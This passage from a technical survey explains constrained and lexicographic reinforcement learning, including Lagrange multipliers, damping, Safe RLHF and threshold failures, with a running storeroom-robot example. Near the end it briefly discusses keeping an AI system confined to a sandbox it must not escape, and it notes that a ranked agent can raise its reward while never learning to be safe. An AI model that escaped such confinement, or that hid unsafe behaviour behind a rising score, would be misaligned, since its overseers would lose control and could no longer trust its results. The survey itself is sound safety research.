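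The table also shows that the robot breaks six items in each of the first three rounds, because λ starts at zero and takes time to rise. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a real storeroom. Zhang and colleagues bound how far the harm can exceed the limit after one ideal update from a policy that meets the limit. However, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, so it may permit a large excess.

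### Damping the multiplier

The cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues shows the same failure on a smooth frontier that curves inward. With a limit of 0.6 and the correct multiplier of 0.75, gradient descent moves away from the desired setting. The multiplier only adds up past violations, so it changes too late to stop this. They found that, depending on the limit, plain updates either circled the solution without settling or stopped at one end of the range.

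One remedy comes from control engineering. A proportional-integral (PI) controller reacts to the current error as well as to the sum of past errors. Applied to the multiplier, it makes the policy train with the weight

λ + c(H − ε),

where λ still accumulates past violations and c sets the strength of the immediate reaction. If harm drifts 0.01 above the limit and c is 12, the weight rises by 0.12 at once.

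PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds (c/2)(H − ε)² to the loss. In the cosine example with ε = 0.6 and λ = 0.75, the second derivative of the loss at the desired setting is

−1.25 + 0.64c.

Without damping, c is zero and the second derivative is negative, so the desired setting is a local maximum. When c exceeds about 1.95, the second derivative is positive and the setting becomes a local minimum, where gradient descent can settle. Ramirez and colleagues used a damping strength of 12 and recovered the correct setting at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

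The squared term also lets the storeroom robot find Brisk. With c = 1, the score is R − λ(H − 4) − ½(H − 4)². At λ = 1.2, Brisk scores 6, Hasty 5.6 and Careful 3.1, and Brisk is the best single plan for any λ between 1 and about 2.17. Once the robot uses Brisk, its harm equals the limit and λ stops changing.

If the robot may randomize and the square applies to expected harm, the 60/40 mixture has the highest score instead, 7.6 at λ = 1.2. Without damping, all mixtures of Hasty and Careful tie at that weight, but only this one has an expected harm of exactly 4 and so avoids the squared penalty. Damping therefore removes both the tie and the dent, which is possible because the score is no longer a weighted sum.

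Damping has mixed results in practice. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared several methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a harm limit of 25. Five tasks rewarded fast movement but penalized excessive speed, and four rewarded reaching goals but penalized entering unsafe areas. The table gives the reward on five of the tasks, with the harm in brackets. PID control also responds to how fast the harm is changing.

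| Task | Plain multiplier | PID control | Augmented Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 75 (2.6) | 91 (4.8) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |

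PID control earned at least as much reward as the plain multiplier on all five movement tasks, and more than twice as much on Hopper, but it lost most of the reward on all four navigation tasks. It was also no better at staying within the limit of 25, which both methods exceeded on four of the nine tasks, though sometimes by less than one unit.

CSPO, the new method, adds an extra correction only while the policy exceeds the limit. The correction is gentler where the measured harm responds more strongly to changes in the policy, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. CSPO stayed below the limit on all nine tasks and often earned the most reward. But Belouadah and colleagues chose a different correction strength for each of the two groups of tasks. CSPO also earned much less reward than PID control on HalfCheetah, where it used only 15.5 of the permitted 25 units of harm.

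### How much tuning a limit saves

Every multiplier method needs a step size, and damping adds another setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues tested whether tuning a step size is any easier than tuning a weight. They used the classifier with the 70% probability target, which all 20 of their fixed weights had missed, and reused the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a plain multiplier that started at zero.

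| Step size | Average probability | Accuracy | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.3% | 99.75% | 0.20 |
| 0.00046 | 51.9% | 100% | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 59.6% | 96.25% | 1.63 |
| 0.00215 | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. The five smallest failed because the multiplier rose too slowly to reach the right value in 10,000 training steps or, with a step size of zero, never changed.

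A finer grid might have included a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment is evidence that a limit takes less tuning, not that it can reach something no weight could. The difference in effort is large, since any step size from 0.00215 to 100 would have worked. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size only means the right problem is solved badly.

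Updating the multiplier adds little computing time. The median training time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds for the classifier, and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes for a network that had to drop half its connections. The search for a fixed weight on the second task took seven training runs, or about 57 minutes at 8.17 minutes each. Ramirez and colleagues say that a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

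The 70% was measured on the 400 points used to train the classifier. A limit that holds on training data may fail on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that a penalty is no more likely to generalize. A designer can measure the harm on data not used in training and, if it is too high, train with a stricter limit. The stricter limit can reduce the reward. If the storeroom's owner trains with a limit of 3 to be sure of staying below 4, the best single plan is Careful, which delivers four boxes instead of Brisk's six.

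### The monitoring problem

Sometimes training produces many policies that meet the limit only on average, and none of them meets it alone. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small monitoring problem. An agent moves between three regions, here called the hub, the east room and the west room. From the hub it must go to one of the rooms. From a room it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hub.

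These limits are minimums instead of maximums, but the method is the same. The agent must spend at least two-thirds of its time in the two rooms, so it can spend at most one-third in the hub. It reaches that maximum by choosing between its two actions with equal probability in every region. If it spends a third of its time in each room and leaves on half of those steps, it also spends a third of its time in the hub.

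With weights instead of limits, the agent earns 1 for each step in the hub, λ₁ for each step in the east room and λ₂ for each step in the west room.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the hub as often as it can, which is every second step.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and is the larger weight, the agent goes to the east room and stays there forever. If λ₂ is the larger, it does the same in the west room.
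- If both weights equal 1, every step earns 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal.

The correct multipliers are therefore 1 and 1, but knowing them doesn't help find the required policy, because every policy ties for best at those weights. The tie between Hasty and Careful was milder, since λ = 1.2 at least excluded the other plans.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one score always has an optimal deterministic policy, while a problem with limits often has only randomized solutions. If the correct weights make a randomized policy optimal, they also make a deterministic one optimal, so the weights alone cannot single out the randomized policy.

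Plain multiplier updates make the agent switch between policies forever. While it neglects the east room, λ₁ grows. Once λ₁ passes 1 and is the larger weight, the agent goes there and stays. It then exceeds its requirement, so λ₁ falls below 1 and the agent leaves. In a simulation with an update every ten steps, the probability of staying in the east room jumped between 0 and 1 and never settled at the required one-half. Over the whole simulation, however, the agent spent a third of its time there.

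Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works whenever some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the rewards collected between updates are an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. The agent's behaviour over time then meets every requirement with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, so it no longer holds if a designer stops the updates and deploys the latest policy.

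Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the agent's state and keep updating them after deployment. During training, the agent sees many combinations of region and multipliers and learns the best action for each. After deployment, it stops learning, but the multipliers start at zero and follow the usual update. Their values record past behavior. As long as λ₁ has not been reset to zero, it is proportional to how much time the agent is behind in the east room. The agent can therefore alternate between policies it has already learned. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied nearly the same update to a deployed agent's penalty weight.

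An agent that already has a policy for each multiplier value can switch at once. Standard training methods switch more slowly because they improve the policy by only a small step after each multiplier update. In a run of 400,000 rounds, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the agent did not change its behaviour until about round 390,000, and it fell further behind in the meantime.

Designers could instead save the policy from every round of training and pick one at random whenever the agent needs to act. Over a long enough period, this gives the same averages. But it requires storing thousands of networks, and averaging their parameters into one network would not generally average their behaviour.

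Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a larger problem, where an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. It had no separate reward to maximize, and the requirements took up only half its time, so the test doesn't show how much reward the method gives up under tight limits.

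The guarantee also concerns long-run averages. A guard that spends all morning in one room and all afternoon in the other might satisfy it, even if the owner wanted both rooms checked every hour.

### Limits in the training of language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. If raters give only one overall preference, they must decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer.

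In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. They then trained the language model to maximize reward while keeping cost within a limit, adjusting the multiplier on cost during training.

A learned cost has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious where the limit should be. Dai and colleagues solved this by also asking raters to label each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained the cost model to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe responses negative ones, which makes zero the boundary between them.

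Their original aim was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

E[C] ≤ −d,

where C is the cost and d is a chosen margin. An average can hide bad responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, although the tenth is far over the boundary. A positive d makes the limit stricter, but it still applies only to the average.

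Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round on, they also collected prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the model. They report that human evaluators found the final model more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca-7B, and that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weight. That improvement over Alpaca-7B can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new prompts, new ratings and newly trained reward and cost models.

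A limit can also keep training from pushing a reward model's score so high that the text gets worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using several reward models that each score a different aspect of the text. They found that the point at which a score stops being useful depends strongly on how the reward models' scores correlate. They therefore gave each reward model a threshold and used Lagrange multipliers to set its weight, so that training would not push any score past its useful range.

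Such thresholds have to come from experiments. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model, in which the researchers first trained models to maximize its score without restriction and found the threshold by comparing the results with a more trusted "gold" evaluator. They then trained a model to stay as close as possible to the original while reaching that threshold. This method needs a trusted evaluator and extra training runs to find the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the thresholds during a single run.

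Some quantities may have no meaningful threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may then be the better choice, for instance when the designer only wants to discourage something mildly or when the measured quantity is a rough proxy. They reserve limits for requirements that are not negotiable, such as that a model produce no unsafe responses. With a fixed penalty, the model might produce a few unsafe responses in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody stated that this exchange was acceptable.

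### How the KL penalty smooths the trade-off

Language-model training has one advantage over the monitoring problem. It usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original version and makes the best policy unique for each multiplier. Suppose that on one prompt the original model is equally likely to answer fully or refuse. The full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy answers fully with probability

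1/(1 + e^(−(2 − 2λ)/β)).

Without the KL penalty, the model would always answer when λ is below 1 and always refuse when λ is above 1. With β = 1, the probability of answering falls smoothly as λ rises. For a limit of −0.5 on the expected cost, λ can settle at about 1.55, where the model answers fully 25% of the time, so there is no need to switch between policies.

The smoothing weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 1.1 cuts full answers from 50% to 12%. A limit on average harm may also guarantee little, since the model in this example satisfies it while giving the harmful answer one time in four.

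### Successors to Safe RLHF

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of several later methods that address the weakness of average limits. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is generating text, so a developer can use it without retraining the model.

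Other papers try to make training more stable or reduce the memory and computation it needs. Safe RLHF needs a lot of both because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points this out and adapts direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference data without reinforcement learning, to work with a limit on average cost.

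*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the last model that training produces, which addresses the difficulty that the monitoring problem exposed. Developers deploy that last model, so a guarantee about the average of all the models during training is of limited use to them. The method uses "optimistic" updates, which are closely related to PI control. It also combines fixed weights, which the designer sets for objectives that may be traded against one another, with multipliers that enforce limits on the objectives that are requirements.

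*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the adjustable multiplier and returns to a fixed penalty to enforce the cost limit, so there is no multiplier to update along with the model.

The case for treating safety and helpfulness separately also applies to models that process images. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) compares its constrained method with methods that train for one objective. On a scale where the original model scores 0.5, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained for safety alone scored 0.703 on one measure and 0.369 on another. The paper reports that its constrained method gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

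Some of the newest tests are much smaller. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a capped multiplier to Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and used a seven-billion-parameter model to score its helpfulness. It checked whether training had converged by tracking the combined score of reward and penalty on separate prompts. That score can settle while the model still exceeds its harm limit, particularly when the multiplier has reached its cap, so a developer has to measure harm separately.

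## Ranking safety ahead of reward

A harm limit requires a number. An owner who cannot name one, but is sure that breakages matter more than deliveries, can use a lexicographic order instead. This order ranks plans by harm first and uses reward only to break ties. The storeroom robot then chooses Idle, because every other plan breaks something. If the owner ranks reward first, the robot chooses Hasty.

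Strict ranking picks only the two ends of the frontier, but two relaxations can reach the plans in between. Slack is how much the owner will give up on the higher-ranked objective to do better on the lower one. With a slack of one unit of harm, the robot finds the least possible harm, which is 0, keeps every plan with a harm of at most 1, and picks the one with the most reward. A threshold is a fixed level beyond which improvement doesn't count. If only harm above 4 counts, Idle, Careful and Brisk tie on safety, and the robot picks Brisk because it has the most reward.

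| Rule | Plans left after the first objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first | Idle | Idle |
| Harm first, with a slack of 1 | Idle, Careful | Careful |
| Harm first, counting only harm above 4 | Idle, Careful, Brisk | Brisk |
| Reward first, with a slack of 4 | Brisk, Hasty | Brisk |
| Reward first | Hasty | Hasty |

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference between a threshold and slack with a journey. A traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, and one who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest has slack. The two can lead to different choices when conditions change. Suppose fragile new stock makes every storeroom plan break five more items. With a slack of 1, the robot still chooses Careful, because the least possible harm has also risen by five. With a threshold of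 4, which every plan now exceeds, it chooses Idle, because Idle exceeds it by the least. If 4 were a hard limit on harm, the problem would have no solution.

Slack has to be measured from the safest available plan, because applying it between pairs of plans can produce a cycle. Suppose three plans have harms of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and a harm difference of 1 is small enough to ignore. The middle plan then beats the safest on reward, and the most harmful plan beats the middle one on reward. But the safest plan beats the most harmful, because their harms differ by 2.

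### Small differences in harm

Suppose two plans have measured harms of 1.00 and 1.01 breakages per run and rewards of 4 and 9 boxes per run. Under a strict ranking, the first plan is chosen, which means giving up five boxes per run to avoid an average of one breakage per hundred runs.

The difference may be noise. If the number of breakages varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, engineers would need about 80,000 runs of each plan for a gap of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. With 100 runs of each, the plan that is truly safer by 0.01 would look worse 47% of the time. A slack of 0.1 lets the robot take the nine boxes, but it only moves the sharp cutoff, so a plan with a measured harm of 1.10 would now qualify and one with 1.11 would not.

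A weighted sum would rank the first of these plans higher only if λ were above 500. In any finite list, a weight above the largest gain in reward per unit of extra harm gives the same choice as ranking harm first. In the storeroom that weight is 4, so a weighted sum can select anything there that strict ranking selects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar point about single actions, that a score enforces a priority as long as it rates the forbidden actions below the best permitted one.

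On a smooth frontier, there may be no finite weight that gives the same result as strict ranking. For example, if the highest reward at harm H is 4√H, a weight of λ gives a harm of 4/λ², which is positive however large λ is, while strict ranking gives zero harm.

### Training an agent on ranked objectives

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of training algorithms for ranked objectives. One family learns action values. An action value Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, and the agent learns a separate value for each objective. With safety ranked above reward, it chooses an action in three steps:

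1. With a small probability that shrinks during training, pick any action at random, to keep exploring.
2. Otherwise, find the best safety value in the current state and discard every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance τ (tau).
3. Filter the remaining actions by their reward values in the same way, and pick at random from those left.

After each action, the agent updates its estimate for each objective i:

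Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_i(s, a) + α(r_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′)).

Here α is the learning rate, r_i is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers only the actions in s′ that pass the filters of all higher-ranked objectives. Suppose that in s′ the robot can take a shortcut that delivers ten boxes and breaks something, or a detour that delivers six and breaks nothing. The robot will never take the shortcut, so the restricted update credits the current action with six boxes, whereas an ordinary update would credit it with ten.

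Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, the rewards must be bounded, and either the agent discounts future rewards or every run ends. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while its learning rate falls at a suitable speed. τ must be positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions.

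Nobody knows that gap before training. Taken literally, the last condition also excludes exact ties, but a strict ranking uses the reward only to break exact ties, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest gap between unequal values. For a larger τ, the guarantee is weaker, and the long-run shortfall on each of the two highest-ranked objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, because losses small enough to be ignored at each step can add up over a run.

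The other family of methods adjusts the policy directly. These methods first improve safety and record the level reached, then maximize reward while keeping safety within τ of that level. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint, as it would for a harm limit, but the limit comes from training instead of the designer. To save time, the algorithm optimizes both objectives at once, with much smaller steps for reward so that safety has almost settled by the time reward has much effect. Each update is then a step on a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

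These algorithms have the same guarantees as the single-objective method they extend. Extending A2C, a common policy-gradient method, gives a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Extending PPO, another common method, gives a policy close to a global optimum if the networks are wide enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that neither family guarantees safe behaviour during training.

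### Comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks, training each algorithm ten times per task. The comparison is only approximate because most of the constrained methods had to keep harm within a stated bound, while the lexicographic agents had to minimize it.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region. The action-value agent earned the most reward of the safer agents. The two policy-gradient agents reduced harm more aggressively but earned less than two of the constrained methods.

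The results were reversed in a grid world with unsafe squares, where the action-value agent was the safest of all but earned no reward, much like Idle. The policy-gradient agents were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either.

The hardest task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as it did under random actions, but it learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agents still improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. That is a doubtful advantage when the first objective is a safety requirement. If a harm limit were impossible to meet, the multiplier would keep growing, and the designer could at least notice the problem. A ranked agent moves on to the reward, so the designer may see its score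 rise and miss that it never learned to be safe.

### A threshold that leads to a dominated policy

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced in 1998, also learns a value for each objective. But it compares an action's value with a fixed threshold rather than with the best available value. Among the actions that reach the threshold, it picks the best on the next objective.

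*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that this method can settle on a dominated policy when actions have random outcomes. In its example, Space Traders, a ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. The ship can take one of three routes on each leg, and a failure on either leg ends the mission.

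| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The owner wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of missions. Of the nine deterministic policies, the best is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units on average, since only 90% of ships make the return trip.

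Thresholded Q-learning starts from the last decision. On the far planet, teleporting has an 85% chance of success and fails the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both pass, and the direct one is faster, so the agent learns to return directly. At the home planet, it then compares its three ways out, given that return:

- Flying out indirectly gives a 90% chance of success and an average time of 19.9.
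- Flying out directly gives 81% and 12.61.
- Teleporting gives 76.5% and about 6.7.

Only the indirect route passes, so the agent flies out by that route and returns directly. This policy has the same 90% chance of success as the best one, but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

The agent makes its mistake on the far planet, where it checks only the chance of success from that point on. Whether a 10% risk on the way back is acceptable depends on how much risk the agent took on the way out. Remembering the rewards so far doesn't help, because every ship that reaches the far planet has received the same success reward, zero, which gives no information about the ships that never arrived. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that methods which choose each action from local values are inherently limited when the threshold applies to an average over many runs. If the threshold applied to each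 run separately, the agent would have to take the indirect route both ways, for a total of 22.

A weighted sum doesn't find the 14.5-unit policy either, because that policy is unsupported. Suppose a ship flies out by teleport 65% of the time and indirectly 35% of the time, and always returns indirectly. It succeeds in 90.25% of missions and takes 13.2 units on average. This mixture is better than the 14.5-unit policy on both measures, but Vamplew and colleagues note that many users would prefer the consistency of a deterministic policy.

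### Attempts at a repair

One remedy is for the agent to commit to a route for both legs before leaving. It could then compare the averages of all nine policies and pick the right one. However, the number of policies grows quickly with the number of legs, and a journey of ten legs with three routes each would have 59,049.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested a version of this idea on Space Traders. They also tried redesigning the rewards and giving the agent statistics from all its runs. They found limitations in these methods and stressed the damage that noisy value estimates do.

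In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent confuse two actions of nearly equal value. With a threshold, a small error can make a good action appear to miss the threshold, and the agent may switch to one with a very different outcome. The desired policy succeeds 90% of the time, two percentage points above the 88% threshold. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Ding and colleagues used, a simple running average of its successes would have a standard deviation of about two points and would fall below the threshold about one time in six. Ding and colleagues also ran experiments in which the learning rate fell to zero, so that the estimates could settle and this problem could be separated from that of local decisions.

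Tercan and Prabhu found another failure that can occur without randomness. In their maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal's reward and the threshold are both 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the final step into the goal has a value of 1. Every earlier action has a value of 0.9 or less and fails the threshold, so the agent takes the quickest route to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it may never get there.

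Their alternative works on the policy as a whole. It finds the most important objective still below its threshold and computes the gradient, the direction of change that would improve this objective fastest. It then turns that direction just far enough to bring it within a set angle of the gradient of every higher-ranked objective. If no direction stays within all the angle limits, it stops. For smooth, concave objectives, Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps improve the current objective without reducing the ones above it, until no direction stays within the limits.

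In training, the method was less reliable than the proof might suggest. It produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 of 10 runs on a maze where avoiding bad tiles took priority, but in only 4 of 10 runs on a maze where reaching the goal took priority. It still did better than thresholded Q-learning, which fails at both kinds of task.

Dornheim's gTLO keeps the action values but trains one network for all thresholds, with the threshold as an input. It restricts the maximum in its update to acceptable actions, much as Skalse and colleagues do. On an image version of the original Deep Sea Treasure, it reached an average hypervolume of 1,154.6, almost that of the full frontier. It first found all ten treasures after about 61,000 training steps on average, while training a separate network for each threshold took about 142,000. Dornheim also tested it on a simulated factory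 process that presses steel sheets into cups, aiming for even walls and low material use. The weighted sum found solutions only near the two ends of the frontier, while gTLO also covered the middle.

gTLO requires that the thresholded reward be zero until the last step. Mission success in Space Traders meets this condition, but gTLO should still make the same mistake there, because it also compares each action's expected value with a fixed threshold. Breakages in a storeroom don't meet it, since they can happen at any time.

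Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use slack in each state and extend ranking to continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. With two objectives, their combined score for an action is

ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a),

where c is 1 if the action's value on the first objective is within the slack of the best, and 0 if it isn't. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action keeps its ordinary value Q₂. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no reward can make up for a forbidden action. The agent learns the first objective, then learns the second using only the actions that remain. Rietz and colleagues prove convergence for the restricted problem and report that, unlike the methods they compared it with, theirs respects the priorities during training as well. Since the slack applies in each state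 separately, small losses can still accumulate over a run.

### Giving up the Continuity axiom

Space Traders defeats a method based on thresholds, but step-by-step decisions work for a strict ranking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, provide an explanation based on expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing the expected value of a single number if they satisfy four axioms:

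- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

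A strict priority for safety violates Continuity. Suppose the owner regards a fire as infinitely bad and prefers ten safe deliveries to four, so that four safe deliveries rank between ten safe deliveries and a fire. The owner prefers ten deliveries to four safe ones if the ten carry no chance of fire, but not if they carry even a one-in-a-billion chance. Continuity requires some probability of fire at which the owner is indifferent between the two options, and no such probability exists.

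In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but it is a list of numbers that must be compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome and preferences among safe lotteries satisfy Continuity. If p is the probability of that outcome and v is the expected utility when it does not occur, the utility is

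(−p, (1 − p)v).

The agent minimizes p and uses v only to break ties. A one-in-three chance of fire makes the first number −1/3, whatever the robot delivers.

They extend this to sequences of events by assuming that past events don't change preferences about the future, except for terminal events, after which nothing matters. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence t is then

u(e, t) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(t),

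where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. All entries above the matrix's diagonal are zero, so later reward can never raise the safety number, though later safety can affect the reward number.

If the diagonal entries are below 1 and the problem is finite, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, just as in a problem with one reward. With a harm limit, the optimal policy may need to randomize, like the mixture of Hasty and Careful, and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to Independence, which strict rankings satisfy but harm limits violate.

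Space Traders shows the violation. If the ship is certain to reach the far planet, the owner prefers the direct return, since its 90% chance of success passes the threshold. If the ship has a 10% chance of being lost on the way out, taking the direct return lowers the total chance of success to 81%, below the threshold, and the owner prefers the indirect return. Adding the same risk of failure to both options reverses the preference. A method that decides each step locally cannot represent this reversal.

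This is compatible with the formula of Rietz and colleagues, which turns a ranking into one score. Their score uses minus infinity, which is not an ordinary number, and the set of forbidden actions depends on values learned in a particular environment. Shakerinava and colleagues consider rewards that express the same priority in any environment, and they accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

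### A path past an unsafe region

Shakerinava and colleagues compare ranking with penalties and limits on a path-planning problem. The agent's goal is to take the shortest path to a target, but the direct way crosses an unsafe region, and harm is the part of the path inside it. Ranking safety first and setting a harm limit of zero both give the shortest path that avoids the region. A positive limit allows the agent to cut through, and so does the penalty in their illustration.

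Whether the penalty fails, however, depends on its weight. Suppose the region is a disc, the target is outside it and harm is the distance travelled inside. Walking along the edge instead of crossing straight through makes that stretch at most π/2 times as long. A penalty above π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, per unit of unsafe distance therefore makes every crossing score worse than the detour, and the agent avoids the region just as the ranked agent does. The advantage of ranking is that it needs no weight, so nobody has to know the region's shape to choose one.

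### Whether safety should ever give way

The main objection to a strict ranking is that it rules out reasonable trades. People drive to the shops even though driving slightly raises their chance of dying. Under a strict ranking, the storeroom robot would choose Idle over Careful even if Careful delivered a million boxes with only one breakage. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that ranking is appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

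The objection is more serious because exact ties in safety are rare. The reward only decides between actions with the same safety value, and in a realistic model two actions seldom have the same value, because almost every action slightly changes the probability of an accident. The reward therefore has almost no influence, and the agent spends all its effort on tiny reductions in risk.

Slack and thresholds answer the objection by allowing trades up to a point, but the owner still has to choose a number, and a threshold brings back the difficulties of Space Traders. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for physical systems such as vehicles, trains an agent from recorded data so that it does no damage while learning. The motivating example is driving, where avoiding collisions comes first, traffic rules second, and comfort or fuel economy last. In the version with one kind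 of harm, each training step adjusts the policy first to reduce harm and then to raise reward. But the reward stage accepts any policy whose expected harm is within a budget, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. The ranking therefore describes the order of training, while the final policy solves a problem with a harm limit. With a budget of 4, the storeroom robot could use Brisk even though Idle is safer.

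Yang and colleagues report that their method had fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods trained on the same kind of data. Those results support training for safety first, but they don't show that a strict ranking is the right goal.

A different reply is to keep the strict ranking but apply it only to a few outcomes that ordinary work doesn't affect. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest confining an AI system to a sandbox, a closed environment that it must not leave. If most actions don't affect whether it escapes, they tie on the safety objective, and the agent chooses among them by reward. This works only if the safety estimate gives exact ties, for instance because a rule marks certain actions as forbidden. A learned probability of escape would differ slightly for every action, so the agent would again have to ignore differences below some tolerance.

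Skalse and colleagues defend ranking on more practical grounds. A designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. If the designer guesses a harm limit, it could be impossible to meet, or so loose that the agent does avoidable damage. Ranking finds the lowest achievable harm without a guess. In the storeroom, though, the robot does the least harm by doing nothing, so ranking is useful only where inaction is unavailable or counts as harm. If the boxes contained medicine and the owner counted each late delivery as a harm, Idle might no longer be the safest plan.

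## Finding many trade-offs first and choosing among them afterwards

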